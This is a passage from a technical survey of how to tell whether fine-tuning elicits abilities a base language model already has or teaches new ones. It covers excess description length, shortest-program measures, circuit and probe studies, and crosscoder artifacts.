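A steering vector of a few thousand numbers is good evidence of elicitation because it has little room to store solutions. The same reasoning can apply to fine-tuning as a whole. Training should need to supply only a few bits of information to bring out an ability the base model already has, but many more to add one it lacks. One bit can select between two equally likely possibilities, and ten bits can select one from 1,024.

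### Excess description length

*Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (Donoway, Joren and colleagues, 2026) turns this idea into a measure called excess description length (EDL). EDL estimates how many bits of generalisable information a model takes from its training data, and an evaluator can calculate it from ordinary training records.

The calculation starts with the loss on each example. If the model gives the correct answer a probability $p$, its loss is $-\log_2 p$ bits. A probability of one half gives a loss of 1 bit, and a probability of one sixteenth gives 4 bits. For $n$ training examples,

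$$\text{EDL}=\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell_i-n\,L_{\text{final}}$$

where $\ell_i$ is the loss on example $i$ just before the model trains on it, and $L_{\text{final}}$ is the finished model's average loss on new examples of the same kind.

Donoway and colleagues explain the formula with a story about Alice and Bob, who have identical copies of the base model and the same training program. Alice has a set of questions with answers, while Bob has only the questions. She sends him the answers one at a time, in a code that uses shorter messages for answers to which the model assigns higher probability. An answer with a loss of 4 bits takes 4 bits to send. After each answer, both train their copies on it, so the copies stay identical and later answers usually take fewer bits. By the end, Bob has the fine-tuned model without receiving any weights.

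The sum in the formula is the total length of Alice's messages. Some of that length comes from details even the finished model can't predict, such as which of two equally good wordings an answer uses. Subtracting $n\,L_{\text{final}}$ removes this part and leaves the information the model absorbed.

Suppose a model trains on five examples, with losses of 4, 1, 0.5, 0.4 and 0.4 bits, and has a final loss of 0.4. The losses add up to 6.3 bits, and subtracting five times 0.4 leaves an EDL of 4.3 bits. Suppose another model's loss falls steadily from 4 to 0.4 bits over 1,000 examples. Its average loss is 2.2 bits, 1.8 above its final loss, so its EDL is about 1,800 bits. Both models' losses fell from 4 bits to 0.4, but the second model absorbed about 400 times as much information.

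This difference could come from the training settings rather than the models. A low learning rate, which makes each update smaller, can stretch a sudden improvement over hundreds of examples and inflate the EDL. Donoway and colleagues say the measure depends on the training algorithm and recommend keeping the algorithm fixed when comparing models. An evaluator should also try several learning rates, because a high EDL at only one of them might just mean the model learned slowly.

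### What the measure counts

Donoway and colleagues use several toy models to show how EDL behaves. In the simplest, the answers are random, like fair coin flips. Each answer takes 1 bit to encode during training and would still take 1 bit afterwards, so the EDL is zero on average. A model can memorise the flips it has seen, but this doesn't help it predict new ones. Shuffling the answers in a real training set is therefore a useful control, because a clearly positive EDL on shuffled answers would mean something is wrong with the measurement.

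In another toy model, a language model asked "What is 2 + 2?" is equally likely to answer the sum ("4"), describe it ("A simple addition problem") or give an equivalent expression ("2 × 2"). A single training example with the answer "4" then supplies about 1.6 bits and settles how to respond to every later sum. The model could already add, so the example only had to indicate which kind of reply was wanted.

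Donoway and colleagues go further and claim that a yes-or-no answer can add at most 1 bit of EDL while picking out one rule from a very large number. That can't be right for the ideal learner they describe. If 1,024 rules are equally likely and a "yes" leaves only one, the learner must have given "yes" a probability of 1 in 1,024, so that answer takes 10 bits to encode. Their proof assumes that only one rule fits the example and that the rules divide evenly among the possible answers, but both can be true only if there are as many answers as rules. The explanation of elicitation doesn't depend on the stronger claim, because a model that has learned the information once can use it on any number of questions.

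EDL can also hide a gain on rare inputs. If training teaches a rule that saves 8 bits on one question in 1,000, the average loss falls by only 0.008 bits. Someone assessing a dangerous skill should therefore measure EDL on examples that require that skill, because the gain could be too small to notice when averaged over a broad mixture of tasks.

Format causes the opposite problem. If every training answer begins "The answer is" and the base model gives that opening a low probability, its loss will be high at first, and early training will supply a lot of information that has nothing to do with solving the problem. Donoway and colleagues suggest scoring only the answer tokens or teaching the format beforehand. Choosing which tokens to score is harder for long written solutions, because the evaluator has to decide which of several hundred tokens reflect the method and which are just wording.

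### How EDL changes with the amount of training

A single EDL figure is hard to interpret, so Donoway and colleagues also look at how EDL changes as the training set grows. The table illustrates this with the two models above, assuming that training stops after the given number of examples and that the loss stays at 0.4 once it reaches that value.

| Training examples | Fast model: total EDL | Fast model: EDL per example | Slow model: total EDL | Slow model: EDL per example |
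|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 bits | 3 | almost 0 | almost 0 |
| 5 | 4.3 bits | 0.86 | 0.05 bits | 0.01 |
| 100 | 4.3 bits | 0.04 | 18 bits | 0.18 |
| 1,000 | 4.3 bits | 0.004 | 1,800 bits | 1.8 |
| 10,000 | 4.3 bits | 0.0004 | 1,800 bits | 0.18 |

The fast model's EDL per example falls from the start, as Donoway and colleagues expect from elicitation. The slow model's rises before it falls, as they expect when training teaches something new. Both fall once the models have finished learning, so an evaluator who tests only large training sets could miss the difference.

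They explain the rise with a model of a task that has $K$ separate parts. The learner must see an example of a part before it can handle that part, and each part it learns saves $\Delta$ bits whenever it comes up. After $n$ random examples, the expected EDL is about

$$K\Delta\left[1-\left(1+\frac{n}{K}\right)e^{-n/K}\right]$$

With 100 parts and a saving of 5 bits, the EDL per example is about 0.4 bits after 20 examples, 1.5 after 179 and 0.5 after 1,000. In a small training set, the parts learned from early examples seldom come up again. As the model covers more of the task, what it has learned helps with more of the other examples. Eventually, new examples mostly repeat what it already knows.

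*Bits That Count* reports that elicitation and teaching show distinct patterns in real models, and that elicitation needs orders of magnitude less information than teaching to reach comparable performance. Its tests cover arithmetic, reading comprehension, science questions, instruction following and multi-step reasoning. Donoway and colleagues describe similar results from a companion study of Llama 3 models with 1 to 8 billion weights, Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 to 14 billion, and a model trained on simple children's stories.

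In the most persuasive of these experiments, the researchers taught a model a relevant skill, such as multiplication in operator notation, before measuring how much information it needed for the target task. The earlier training reduced that amount by a factor of about 10 to 100 and changed the pattern from the one seen in teaching to the one seen in elicitation. Comparing two different tasks would give less clear evidence, because one might simply be harder. However, a skill just drilled into a small model may be easier to bring out than one a large model picked up from scattered examples in pre-training.

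### Counting the weights that training changes

Another way to limit the information is to let training change only a few weights. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models*, a 2025 conference paper, reports that training between 10 and 100 randomly chosen weights recovered up to 50% of the performance gap between the base model and a fully fine-tuned one. Training thousands to tens of thousands recovered 95%. In the running example, where full fine-tuning raises the success rate from 11% to 73%, recovering 50% of the gap would mean a success rate of 42%, and recovering 95% would mean 70%.

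If each weight takes 16 bits to store, 100 weights hold at most 1,600 bits, or 200 bytes. A short random seed is enough to record which weights the program chose. Therefore, as with the steering vectors, most of the computation must come from weights that training did not change.

These figures are upper bounds on the number of weights needed, since a better choice than a random one might need fewer. They also measure the size of the final change, not the amount of data used to find it. Training may have to process thousands of examples to find the right values for 100 weights. This matters for misuse because a small change might take a lot of training to find but be very easy to share.

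The same approach applies to LoRA, a common method that freezes the base model and trains a small set of added weights called an adapter. An adapter that is too small for the information in the training data should do worse than full fine-tuning. Donoway and colleagues report that adapters begin to do worse at about 0.01 to 0.1 bits of EDL per trainable weight when the ability is latent, and at more than 1 bit per weight when training has to teach it.

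Oddly, adapters fall behind much sooner in elicitation. Tan, Du and Feng (2026) found in *How Many Bits Can an Adapter Write?* that adapters can memorise a couple of bits per trainable weight, so an adapter that absorbs 0.01 bits per weight is far from full. Donoway and colleagues say that the cause and exact values of these thresholds are open questions. An evaluator could use the thresholds to roughly compare two models trained in the same way, but not as a general test.

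### The shortest program that reaches a score

Vergara-Browne and colleagues compare prompts, training examples and changed weights on a single scale. They define the complexity of a task $T$ at a score $\delta$, given a model with weights $\theta$, as the length of the shortest program that reaches the score with the model's help:

$$C(T_\delta\mid\theta)=\min_P\{\text{length}(P):\text{score}(P,\theta)\ge\delta\}$$

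The program can run the model freely, but it must contain anything else it needs for the task. A program that uses a prompt has to contain the prompt, and one that fine-tunes the model has to contain either the training examples or the changes to the weights. The researchers count the Python script toward the program's length but leave out standard software libraries. They use the model to compress any text, so text the model predicts well adds little to the length.

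On this account, the superficial alignment hypothesis is that a pre-trained model lets a short program score highly on many tasks that would otherwise need a very long one. This makes the hypothesis measurable, although someone still has to decide how short the program must be and how high the scores must be.

A program of only 4,358 bits (545 bytes) raised the score of Olmo3-32B, an open model with 32 billion weights, to 72.2% on the GSM8K math word problems. Without adaptation, the pre-trained models scored between 2.6% and 29.6%. The script alone takes about 2,800 bits in programs that train on a few examples and 3,700 in those that use a prompt, so at most about 1,500 bits were specific to mathematics, equivalent to about 190 characters of plain text.

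The same model reached 78.4% with a program of about 1.2 million bits, roughly the size of a small photograph. That program was about 275 times as large as the one that reached 72.2%, and even larger programs brought no substantial improvement.

As a control, the researchers applied the same methods to untrained networks. Olmo3-7B's best score on GSM8K was 1.1% with random weights and 67.6% after pre-training. The prompts, examples and adapters therefore couldn't supply the ability without a pre-trained model.

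Before post-training, the fine-tuning that turned these models into assistants, Olmo3-7B needed a program of about 5 million bits to reach its best GSM8K score and 25 million to reach its best score on IFEval, a test of following precise instructions. SmolLM3, with 3 billion weights, needed about 50 billion bits for its best GSM8K score. After post-training, programs longer than about 10,000 bits made little further difference. Vergara-Browne and colleagues interpret this as post-training bringing out what the models learned in pre-training.

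However, the same drop would occur if post-training had taught the ability from scratch, because any model that can solve the problems needs only a short program to make it do so. The researchers also note that both models' post-training included training data for GSM8K and IFEval, which could explain part of the drop. They ran further tests on translation and on judging whether one statement follows from another to help separate these effects.

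Measuring how much information post-training had to supply requires the length of the shortest program that raises the *pre-trained* model to the post-trained model's score. The researchers found no such program for SmolLM3 on GSM8K. Their best result with the pre-trained model was 58.4%, while the post-trained model reached 82.8%. SmolLM3's post-training data was about 150 gigabytes, so it could easily have supplied something new.

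### Two objections to the superficial alignment hypothesis

Raghavendra and colleagues object that a small set of examples isn't enough, since scores in their experiments kept rising as they added more, up to 10,000 in some cases. In models from the Llama-2, Llama-3 and Mistral families, accuracy $P$ roughly followed a power law in the number of examples $D$:

$$P\propto D^{1/b}$$

Here $b$ is a constant fitted for each model and task. For instance, if ten times as many examples multiplied accuracy by 1.3, a model that scored 40% after 100 examples would score 52% after 1,000 and 68% after 10,000. The pattern held for mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning questions, but was less regular for instruction following.

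Vergara-Browne and colleagues reply that the hypothesis has to specify a score. A model may need very little information to reach 72% and a great deal to reach 80%. Specifying a score answers the objection that scores don't level off quickly, but it makes the hypothesis weaker than the original claim that later training teaches a model which format to use. Both sets of results show that training has to supply little for the early gains and much more for the later ones.

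Raghavendra and colleagues also tested whether fine-tuning can add facts. They collected 100 news events from after Llama-3-8B's training data ended and fine-tuned the model on a direct question about each. Accuracy on those questions rose from 8% to 65%, but the model had trained on the same questions, so this could be memorisation. A better test used questions that required a further step. For example, after learning that Miley Cyrus had the most-streamed song of 2023 on Spotify, the model had to name the father of the artist with that song. Accuracy on these questions rose from 12% to 37%. For a copy that had first trained on multi-step reasoning, without any facts about the new events, accuracy rose from 27% to 55%.

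Fine-tuning clearly supplied information in this experiment that the base model lacked. This contradicts the claim that models learn all their knowledge in pre-training, although Zhou and colleagues wrote only that models learn it "almost entirely" at that stage.

Chen, Perin and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment*, make a different objection. They define knowledge as superficial if a model can gain it by changing only its output layer, the last set of weights, which turns the network's internal activity into token scores. They trained a new output layer for Llama-2 base models to match the token probabilities of the chat versions, and kept everything before it fixed. The results for the models with 7 and 13 billion weights were:

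| Test | Base model, 7B / 13B | New output layer, 7B / 13B | Chat model, 7B / 13B |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K accuracy | 3.7% / 6.6% | 14.0% / 22.6% | 23.0% / 32.4% |
| Truthful and informative answers (TruthfulQA) | 34% / 23% | 66% / 55% | 68% / 71% |
| Harmful answers (AdvBench) | 66% / 80% | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% |

The new output layer recovered all of the improvement in safety but only about 58% of that in mathematics. In one example, the altered model set out a bakery bill correctly but added $204, $160 and $330 to get $894. The chat model got the correct total of $694. Chen, Perin and colleagues conclude that mathematical reasoning needs changes deeper in the network.

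Vergara-Browne and colleagues see no reason to limit superficial knowledge to what an output layer can use. When they tried the method on Olmo3-7B, it produced programs that were neither short nor accurate. The output layer of Llama-2-7B has about 131 million weights, so replacing it can take far more information than adding a steering vector halfway through the network. But the vector changes all the later computation, while a new output layer doesn't change the internal computation on any given text.

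The output-layer test measures how much of a gain is possible without changing the base model's internal processing, while program length measures the least information one has to add to get the gain by any means. A gain could require a change to internal processing that takes only a few hundred bits to describe, in which case the two definitions would lead to opposite conclusions.

### How much information a reward can carry

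EDL applies to supervised fine-tuning, where each example includes an answer. Donoway and colleagues say that extending it to reinforcement learning needs further work. A simpler calculation still gives an upper limit on how much information the rewards can supply.

A right-or-wrong reward carries at most 1 bit per sampled answer. *sft v rl* (2025), a blog post, relays an estimate that training on 10,000 MATH problems, with 32 answers to each, supplies at most 320,000 bits. The smallest standard LoRA adapter for Llama-3.1-8B has about 3 million trainable weights, which by Tan and colleagues' measure can store about 20 times that much information. This would help explain why reinforcement learning can work with small adapters.

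Most rewards carry less than one bit because they are partly predictable. At a success rate of 11%, each reward carries about half a bit on average. If the model succeeds once in 10,000 attempts, all 320,000 rewards together carry only about 470 bits. A written solution can supply much more than a single reward, since 300 tokens with an average loss of half a bit per token come to 150 bits. A distilled model may therefore receive thousands of times as much information as a model trained with RLVR, which is another reason to be careful when comparing the two methods.

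A limit of 320,000 bits doesn't show that reinforcement learning only elicits abilities, because that many bits could easily describe a new method. It is more than 70 times the length of the program that took Olmo3-32B to 72.2% on GSM8K. The stronger reason to expect elicitation is that the training can only reward answers the model has sampled.

An evaluator could estimate the EDL indirectly for a model trained with reinforcement learning by using supervised training to teach the base model to predict the trained model's correct answers. The EDL would measure how much information the base model has to absorb to predict them, including information about phrases the trained model uses often. The resulting model might predict this text without being able to solve new problems, so the evaluator would also have to check its accuracy on them.

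### Whether few bits mean elicitation

A small amount of information can still be new. The random 20-digit account number from earlier takes about 66 bits to specify, yet no base model could have learned it beforehand. If a model's candidates for each answer to 100 questions about recent news are 1,000 equally likely names, fine-tuning can supply all 100 answers with about 1,000 bits, less than a quarter of the 4,358-bit program. An evaluator who classed everything below some number of bits as elicitation would get both cases wrong.

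Testing the model on different questions rules out this kind of memorisation. An account number helps with one question, while an elicited mathematical ability should help with thousands that weren't in the training data. But a short message can also carry a new general rule. Suppose a researcher invents an operation that combines two numbers $a$ and $b$ into

$$ua+vb+w$$

and chooses $u$, $v$ and $w$ at random from the whole numbers between −10 and 10. About 13 bits specify the rule. A base model that can already multiply and add might learn it from a few examples and then apply it to numbers it has never seen. The rule would be new to the model, but the arithmetic would not.

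A low figure is therefore good evidence that the base model supplied most of the competence, including any ability to learn quickly from examples. But we can't tell from it whether the model already had the complete skill or combined familiar skills in a new way. "More often", "recombination" and a small piece of "new information", all from the earlier ladder of claims, could each need very few bits.

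High figures are harder to interpret because program lengths are only upper bounds. A shorter program may exist that nobody has found, and no procedure can find the shortest one in every case. The bound can be very loose. SmolLM3's is 50 billion bits, about the size of all the model's weights, whereas Vergara-Browne and colleagues put the compressed GSM8K training data at about 30 million bits. If the weights came from training on that data and a program could repeat the training exactly, a program containing the data and the training instructions would reach the same score at less than a thousandth of the length.

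There is also no agreed boundary between few bits and many. Vergara-Browne and colleagues found no principled way to choose one, so they report the whole trade-off between program length and score. Donoway and colleagues state their thresholds for adapters per trainable weight, which doesn't give a total number of bits that would separate elicitation from teaching.

Comparing the base model with others trained under the same conditions is more informative. An evaluator could measure EDL for the base model, for a copy already taught the skill in a different format, and for a weaker model that lacks the skill. All three should train on the same examples at several learning rates and reach the same final loss. Repeating the runs with the examples in different orders would show how much the figures vary by chance. Suppose EDL is 50 bits for the copy and 4,000 for the weaker model. If it is 70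 for the base model, that model probably had most of the skill already, while 3,500 would suggest that training had to supply much of it. A figure of 500 would be inconclusive.

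## Comparing the internal mechanisms of both models

Neither success rates nor the amount of information that training supplied can show whether fine-tuning built a new mechanism, so an evaluator has to compare the internal mechanisms of the original and fine-tuned models.

Fine-tuning normally keeps the network's layout, so each component of the original model has a counterpart in the fine-tuned one. A transformer processes text in layers. For each token it keeps a long list of numbers, the residual stream, and every layer reads from this list and adds to it. Layers contain attention heads, which bring in information from earlier tokens, and blocks of neurons, which transform the information at a single token. The numbers these components produce for a given text are their activations. Researchers can run the same text through both models and compare a head's activations in one with those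 of the same head in the other.

### A thin wrapper around an old ability

Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023), in *Mechanistically Analyzing the Effects of Fine-Tuning on Procedurally Defined Tasks*, trained small transformers on strings from an artificial grammar. One pre-training task was to count how often a letter, usually *a*, appeared in a string. They then fine-tuned the models to count *b*. In some of the fine-tuning data, every string had exactly one more *b* than *a*, so a model could get the right answer by counting *a* and adding one.

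Models that had rarely counted *b* in pre-training took this shortcut. They did well on new strings with the same fixed difference and badly on strings without it. Jain and colleagues call the extra step a wrapper, meaning a small change on top of an ability that is still intact. They looked for it in three ways:

- Probing trains a simple classifier to read a quantity from a model's activations. In most settings, a probe could still read the number of *a*'s from the fine-tuned model's middle layers, although the model no longer reported it.
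- Pruning removes parts of the network. After fine-tuning at a low learning rate, removing 5 to 15 neurons improved the model's counting of *a* and worsened its counting of *b*.
- Reverse fine-tuning trains the model on its old task again. If pre-training had included plenty of *b*, the ability to count *a* came back within 100 to 1,000 steps. If *b* had been rare, it took about 3,000 steps. A comparison model that had only ever counted *b* needed 4,500 steps and a higher learning rate to learn to count *a*.

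The researchers also used models whose mechanism they knew exactly, because a program called Tracr had translated a counting algorithm directly into the models' weights. After fine-tuning at a low learning rate, these models' attention heads still attended to *a*.

In a more realistic test, Jain and colleagues trained language models on children's stories and then fine-tuned them to stop writing plot twists. One of these models put a twist in 12% of its stories, the same share as a control model that had never seen twists in pre-training. After 30 steps of training to write twists, the fine-tuned model put them in 56% of its stories and the control in 31%. Almost all the percentages in this test are multiples of one sixteenth, so each may come from as few as 16 stories. The training loss is better evidence. Within 300 steps, it fell lower in the fine-tuned models than it ever did in the controls.

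These results mainly concern abilities that fine-tuning seems to remove, and they suggest that safety training can be easy to undo. They also show that better performance doesn't always mean a new ability, since an evaluator who tested the shortcut model only on strings like its training data would have wrongly concluded that it had learned to count *b*.

Jain and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning rarely alters a model's underlying abilities, but they used learning rates 10 and 100 times lower than the average in pre-training. The higher rate damaged the old ability more. They also note that when models did learn to count *b* properly, accuracy was low at first, so the models had learned this during fine-tuning.

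### The same circuit after fine-tuning

A circuit is a small set of components and connections that together carry out a task. In *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms*, Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2024) looked for one in Llama-7B and three fine-tuned versions of it. The models read a list of what was in each of seven boxes ("The apple is in Box F, the computer is in Box Q, ...") and had to name the object in one of them. Fine-tuning on arithmetic had improved this skill, although the training data didn't mention boxes.

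To find the circuit, the researchers used path patching. They ran the model on a normal prompt but replaced the information passing between two components with the information from a scrambled prompt. If this made the correct object much less probable, they added the path to the circuit. The final circuit had 72 attention heads. They tested it by replacing every other head's output with its average, so that those heads carried no information about the particular prompt:

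| Model | Fine-tuning data | Accuracy of the whole model | Accuracy with Llama-7B's 72 heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-7B | none | 66% | 66% |
| Vicuna-7B | conversations | 67% | 65% |
| Goat-7B | arithmetic, through a LoRA adapter | 82% | 73% |
| FLoat-7B | arithmetic, all weights | 82% | 72% |

The same circuit of heads accounts for much of the accuracy of all four models, since random sets of the same size scored 1% at most. Prakash and colleagues measure the circuit's contribution by faithfulness, the share of the whole model's accuracy that the circuit recovers, which is 89% for Goat. But the base model, Llama, already had most of that accuracy. Goat gained 16 points over Llama, and the circuit accounts for only 7 of them, or 44%. The rest of the gain depended on other heads.

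The researchers searched for circuits in Goat and FLoat separately and found larger ones, with 175 heads, that included nearly all of the original 72. The added heads did the same jobs as the old ones. One group reads the structure of the list, a second finds the position of the right object, a third passes that position on, and a fourth fetches the object. The researchers identified these jobs by patching in activations from a prompt where the right object was elsewhere in the list. If the model then named the object at that new position, the patched heads carried information about position.

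They also introduced cross-model activation patching, which runs both models on the same prompt and copies selected activations from one to the other. Copying the outputs of the fetching heads from Goat or FLoat into Llama raised Llama's accuracy to that of the fine-tuned model. But those outputs already encode the correct object, so the patch gives Llama something close to the finished answer. Copying the outputs of the heads that pass on the position also improved Llama's accuracy considerably. This second result is more informative, because Llama still had to find the object at that position.

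*Weight Patching* (2026) notes that patching activations locates where information starts to affect the output, which may be far from the weights that produced it. So if patching one late group of heads restores the whole gain, an evaluator can't conclude that training changed only that group.

### Tasks that the base model fails

In *Towards Understanding Fine-Tuning Mechanisms of LLMs via Circuit Analysis*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) object that earlier studies chose tasks the base model already did well. They fine-tuned three models with 1.4 to 6.7 billion weights on arithmetic tasks with more room for improvement. For example, full fine-tuning raised accuracy from 18% to 79% on addition and subtraction with numbers up to 300, and from 16% to 92% on continuing number sequences.

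At each stage of training, Wang and colleagues scored every connection in the network by its effect on the output and kept the top 5% as the circuit. They then counted the components and connections that entered or left the circuit between stages. As a share of the original circuit, connections changed two to three times as much as components. The researchers conclude that fine-tuning mostly rewires components that the circuit already contains.

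This ratio partly results from the counting method. A component stays in the circuit as long as at least one of its connections does, so a head with ten connections could lose nine and gain nine others without counting as changed. The circuits in the original models are also harder to interpret, because a circuit that closely matches a model with 18% accuracy mostly reproduces wrong answers.

A practical test gives better evidence that the changed connections matter. Wang and colleagues trained one LoRA adapter with extra capacity in the five layers where the most connections had changed, and another with the same extra capacity in five random layers. The first reached 92.2% on sequences and the second reached 81.7%.

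They also looked for signs of recombination, using two-step problems such as $(61-45)\times 45$. They merged the circuit for addition and subtraction with the one for multiplication and division. Of the 100 most important connections in the merged circuit, 69 were also in the top 100 for the two-step circuit. The two single-step circuits shared 51 of their top 100 connections with each other, so the extra overlap is real but modest. Merging circuits for two unrelated tasks would have been a better control.

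The conflict with Prakash and colleagues' result probably comes in part from the choice of task. A model that finds the right box 66% of the time must already have a working circuit, and training can improve accuracy by strengthening that circuit. A model that almost always fails may have no such circuit, so whatever produces its correct answers after training will look new. A study that includes only one kind of task will therefore tend to conclude either that training strengthens existing circuits or that it creates new ones.

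The measurements also differ, because Prakash and colleagues tested how much of the old circuit still worked, while Wang and colleagues counted what had changed. Goat's circuit grew from 72 heads to 175, but Prakash and colleagues call this an enhancement because the new heads perform the same functions as the old ones. A fairer comparison would apply both measures to a series of tasks on which the base model's accuracy ranges from near zero to about 90%. It would also need to measure how much the circuit varies when the search is repeated on the same model with different examples.

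### An old signal with a new effect

Sometimes the base model has part of a mechanism but doesn't use it as the fine-tuned model does. In *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*, Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025) found this with backtracking, where a model abandons one line of reasoning and tries another. They compared Llama-3.1-8B with DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a version of it that DeepSeek fine-tuned on R1's reasoning.

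They collected reasoning written by the distilled model and used GPT-4o to mark where it backtracked. They then ran this text through the base model and recorded its activations at layer 10, about 8 to 13 tokens before each place where the distilled model backtracked. From these they subtracted the average activation over all the reasoning, which gave a direction they could add to either model as a steering vector.

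Adding this direction to the distilled model made it backtrack more, and worked about as well as adding a direction taken from the distilled model itself. The two directions had a cosine similarity of 0.74, where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated. Neither direction made the base model backtrack.

Ward and colleagues checked which output tokens the direction directly promoted and found that it did not strongly promote words like "wait", so it didn't work just by making those words more likely. It also increased backtracking much more than the other interventions they tried, although random noise increased it somewhat.

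These results place the change between elicitation and new competence. The base model already represented something that tends to come before backtracking, but only the fine-tuned model backtracked in response to it. On the ladder of claims, this would be a new mechanism made partly from an existing component.

The evidence that the base model couldn't respond to the direction is weaker. Ward and colleagues measured backtracking by how often the model wrote "wait" or "hmm", but a base model might change course without using either word, as Qwen2.5-7B did in the earlier example when it got a negative number of residents. The direction was also active during much of the distilled model's reasoning, including where the model didn't backtrack, so the direction can only be part of the mechanism. Ward and colleagues tested one pair of models and present the result mainly as proof that such representations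 exist.

### Looking inside models trained with reinforcement learning

Park, Jeong and Kang (2025), in *Thinking Sparks!*, compared circuits in Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B during supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and GRPO. SFT on worked solutions added many new attention heads to the circuit, and most of them stayed. GRPO added fewer, and heads joined and left the circuit as the reward rose and fell. They interpret this as a sign that GRPO mainly makes better use of what the model already has.

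Their method may have found attention heads for style as well as reasoning. They located a circuit by contrasting typical openings from the two models, such as "To determine" for the base model and "Okay, so I have this problem" for the reasoning model. A circuit found this way could include heads whose only role is to produce the reasoning model's kind of opening.

Switching off the new attention heads didn't settle whether they matter for reasoning. In a distilled model with 1.5 billion weights, the AIME 2024 score fell from 30.0% to 26.6%, a difference of one problem. In one with 7 billion weights, the score rose from 40.0% to 53.3%.

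Bangera and Gupta (2026), in *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*, followed the one-billion-weight model OLMo-2-1B-Instruct through 13 stages of RLVR. They inserted mistakes into its correct solutions to GSM8K problems, for instance by adding 3 to a number, and trained probes to detect from the model's activations whether a solution contained a mistake. They scored each probe by AUROC, the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen solution with a mistake above a randomly chosen correct one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

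When the mistake was adding 3, the score stayed between 0.798 and 0.840 throughout training, with no clear trend. Scores for two other kinds of mistake were similarly flat. Meanwhile, pass@1 rose from 58.0% to 61.3%. Bangera and Gupta also trained a probe to tell early stages of training from late ones. It scored 0.93 at the final answer token but close to chance during the reasoning. They conclude that RLVR changed the model's output without changing how it represents errors.

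This is useful evidence about one representation, but it doesn't establish the much broader claim in the paper's title. The first model in the study had already had 200 steps of RLVR, so there is no comparison with the model before RLVR, and the later gain was only 3.3 points. In a further check across layers, the probes scored as high as 0.983, which leaves almost no room for RLVR to improve the representation. The probe that recognised the stage of training shows that the method can detect some changes, but not that it would detect a change in how the model represents errors.

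A probe score that stays the same after fine-tuning also can't show whether the model came to use the information more. Suppose a model represents the fact that a step is wrong both before and after fine-tuning, but only corrects the mistake after. The probe would score the same both times. To detect this change, an evaluator could insert a wrong step and count how often each model corrects it.

Finding information in a model's activations with a probe doesn't show that the model uses it. *Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?* (2026) examines a board-game model trained with reinforcement learning. Probes could identify basic properties of the position perfectly even before this training. But pushing the activations along the direction that indicates whose turn it is never made the model switch from a move for X to a move for O. Random pushes did disrupt its output when they were strong enough,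 so changing the activations did affect the computation. The model evidently represented whose turn it was along that direction but didn't rely on that direction alone to choose a move.

Exchanging activations between models is a better test of use. *The Thinking Leakage in Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2026) does this with an 8-billion-parameter model after reinforcement learning had raised its accuracy from 18.9% to 41.1%. The paper takes the part of the trained model's activations that differs between its modes with and without explicit thinking, and replaces it with the original model's values. This lowered accuracy by 11.7 points more than replacing a comparison set of directions did, a difference of about half the training gain. The result suggests that much of the improvement came through a distinction between modes, which would be a form of selection.

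### Features that seem to belong to only one model

The methods so far require researchers to know what they are looking for. A crosscoder can search more widely. It extends the sparse autoencoder, which earlier work used to find persona features, by learning one dictionary of features for both models. Each feature $j$ has a single strength $f_j$ on a given text but a separate direction in each model:

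$$h^{\text{base}}\approx\sum_j f_j\,d_j^{\text{base}}+b^{\text{base}},\qquad h^{\text{tuned}}\approx\sum_j f_j\,d_j^{\text{tuned}}+b^{\text{tuned}}$$

Here $h$ stands for a model's activations and $b$ for a constant. A feature whose direction has zero length in the base model contributes nothing there, and researchers had taken this as a sign that fine-tuning introduced the feature.

*Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) showed that the usual training method can create such features by mistake. That method penalizes the length of every direction so that the crosscoder describes each text with few features. The penalty can cause this mistake in two ways.

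The first is complete shrinkage. Suppose a feature contributes 1 unit to the fine-tuned model's activations and 0.15 to the base model's. The crosscoder sets the feature's length in each model to minimise the squared error plus, say, 0.4 times that length. The best length is then 0.2 below the true contribution, or zero if the contribution is less than 0.2. The feature gets a length of 0.8 in the fine-tuned model and zero in the base model, so it appears to be new even though both models have it.

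The second is latent decoupling. If a feature is equally strong in both models, the crosscoder can describe it with one shared entry of length 1 in each model, or with two entries, one for each model. The total penalty is 2 either way. With two entries, an old feature seems to have disappeared and a new one seems to have replaced it. Minder and colleagues found such pairs pointing in exactly the same direction.

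Researchers compared the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B at the middle layer. The usual method found 3,176 features that seemed unique to the chat model. The researchers then measured how well each feature's direction in the chat model could explain the base model's activations, and found that most of the 3,176 were not specific to the chat model. An alternative method, BatchTopK, largely avoided this error. It keeps only the strongest features in each batch of text and does not penalise the length of their direction vectors.

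The remaining features had clear meanings. Some activated on harmful requests, others on false statements by the user or questions about the model's own experiences. Minder and colleagues tested the features' effects by adding them to the base model's activations and running the result through the chat model's later layers. Near the start of a response, the more chat-specific half of the top 3,176 BatchTopK features closed 50% of the gap between the outputs, and the other half closed 6%.

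But the dictionary was far from complete. Over whole responses, the parts of the activations it missed accounted for at least as much of the difference as the parts it captured. A skill that develops over several hundred tokens of reasoning could easily be missing from it.

Even a genuine chat-only feature may not be new. Minder and colleagues say a crosscoder can't distinguish a feature that fine-tuning created from an old one that now responds to different text. A base model might have a refusal feature that is active when a character in a story turns down a request. If fine-tuning makes it active when a user asks for something harmful, the crosscoder could classify it as chat-only. To check, an evaluator would have to look for the same direction in the base model across a wide range of text, including stories.

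### Small changes to the weights

Fine-tuning often changes a network in a simple way, but the model may still have learned a lot. *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (2026) reports that copying activations along 16 directions from a fine-tuned model into its base model recovered 91–94% of the fine-tuned model's performance. But the fine-tuned model computes new values along these directions for every input, and 16 numbers are enough to encode an answer it has already worked out. The result therefore doesn't show how much computation went into producing those values.

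Changes to the weights need similar care. The simplest change to a weight matrix $W$ has rank one, which means that it is the product of two vectors:

$$(W+uv^{\top})x=Wx+(v^{\top}x)\,u$$

The matrix's output is then what it was before, plus $u$ scaled by how strongly the input $x$ points along $v$.

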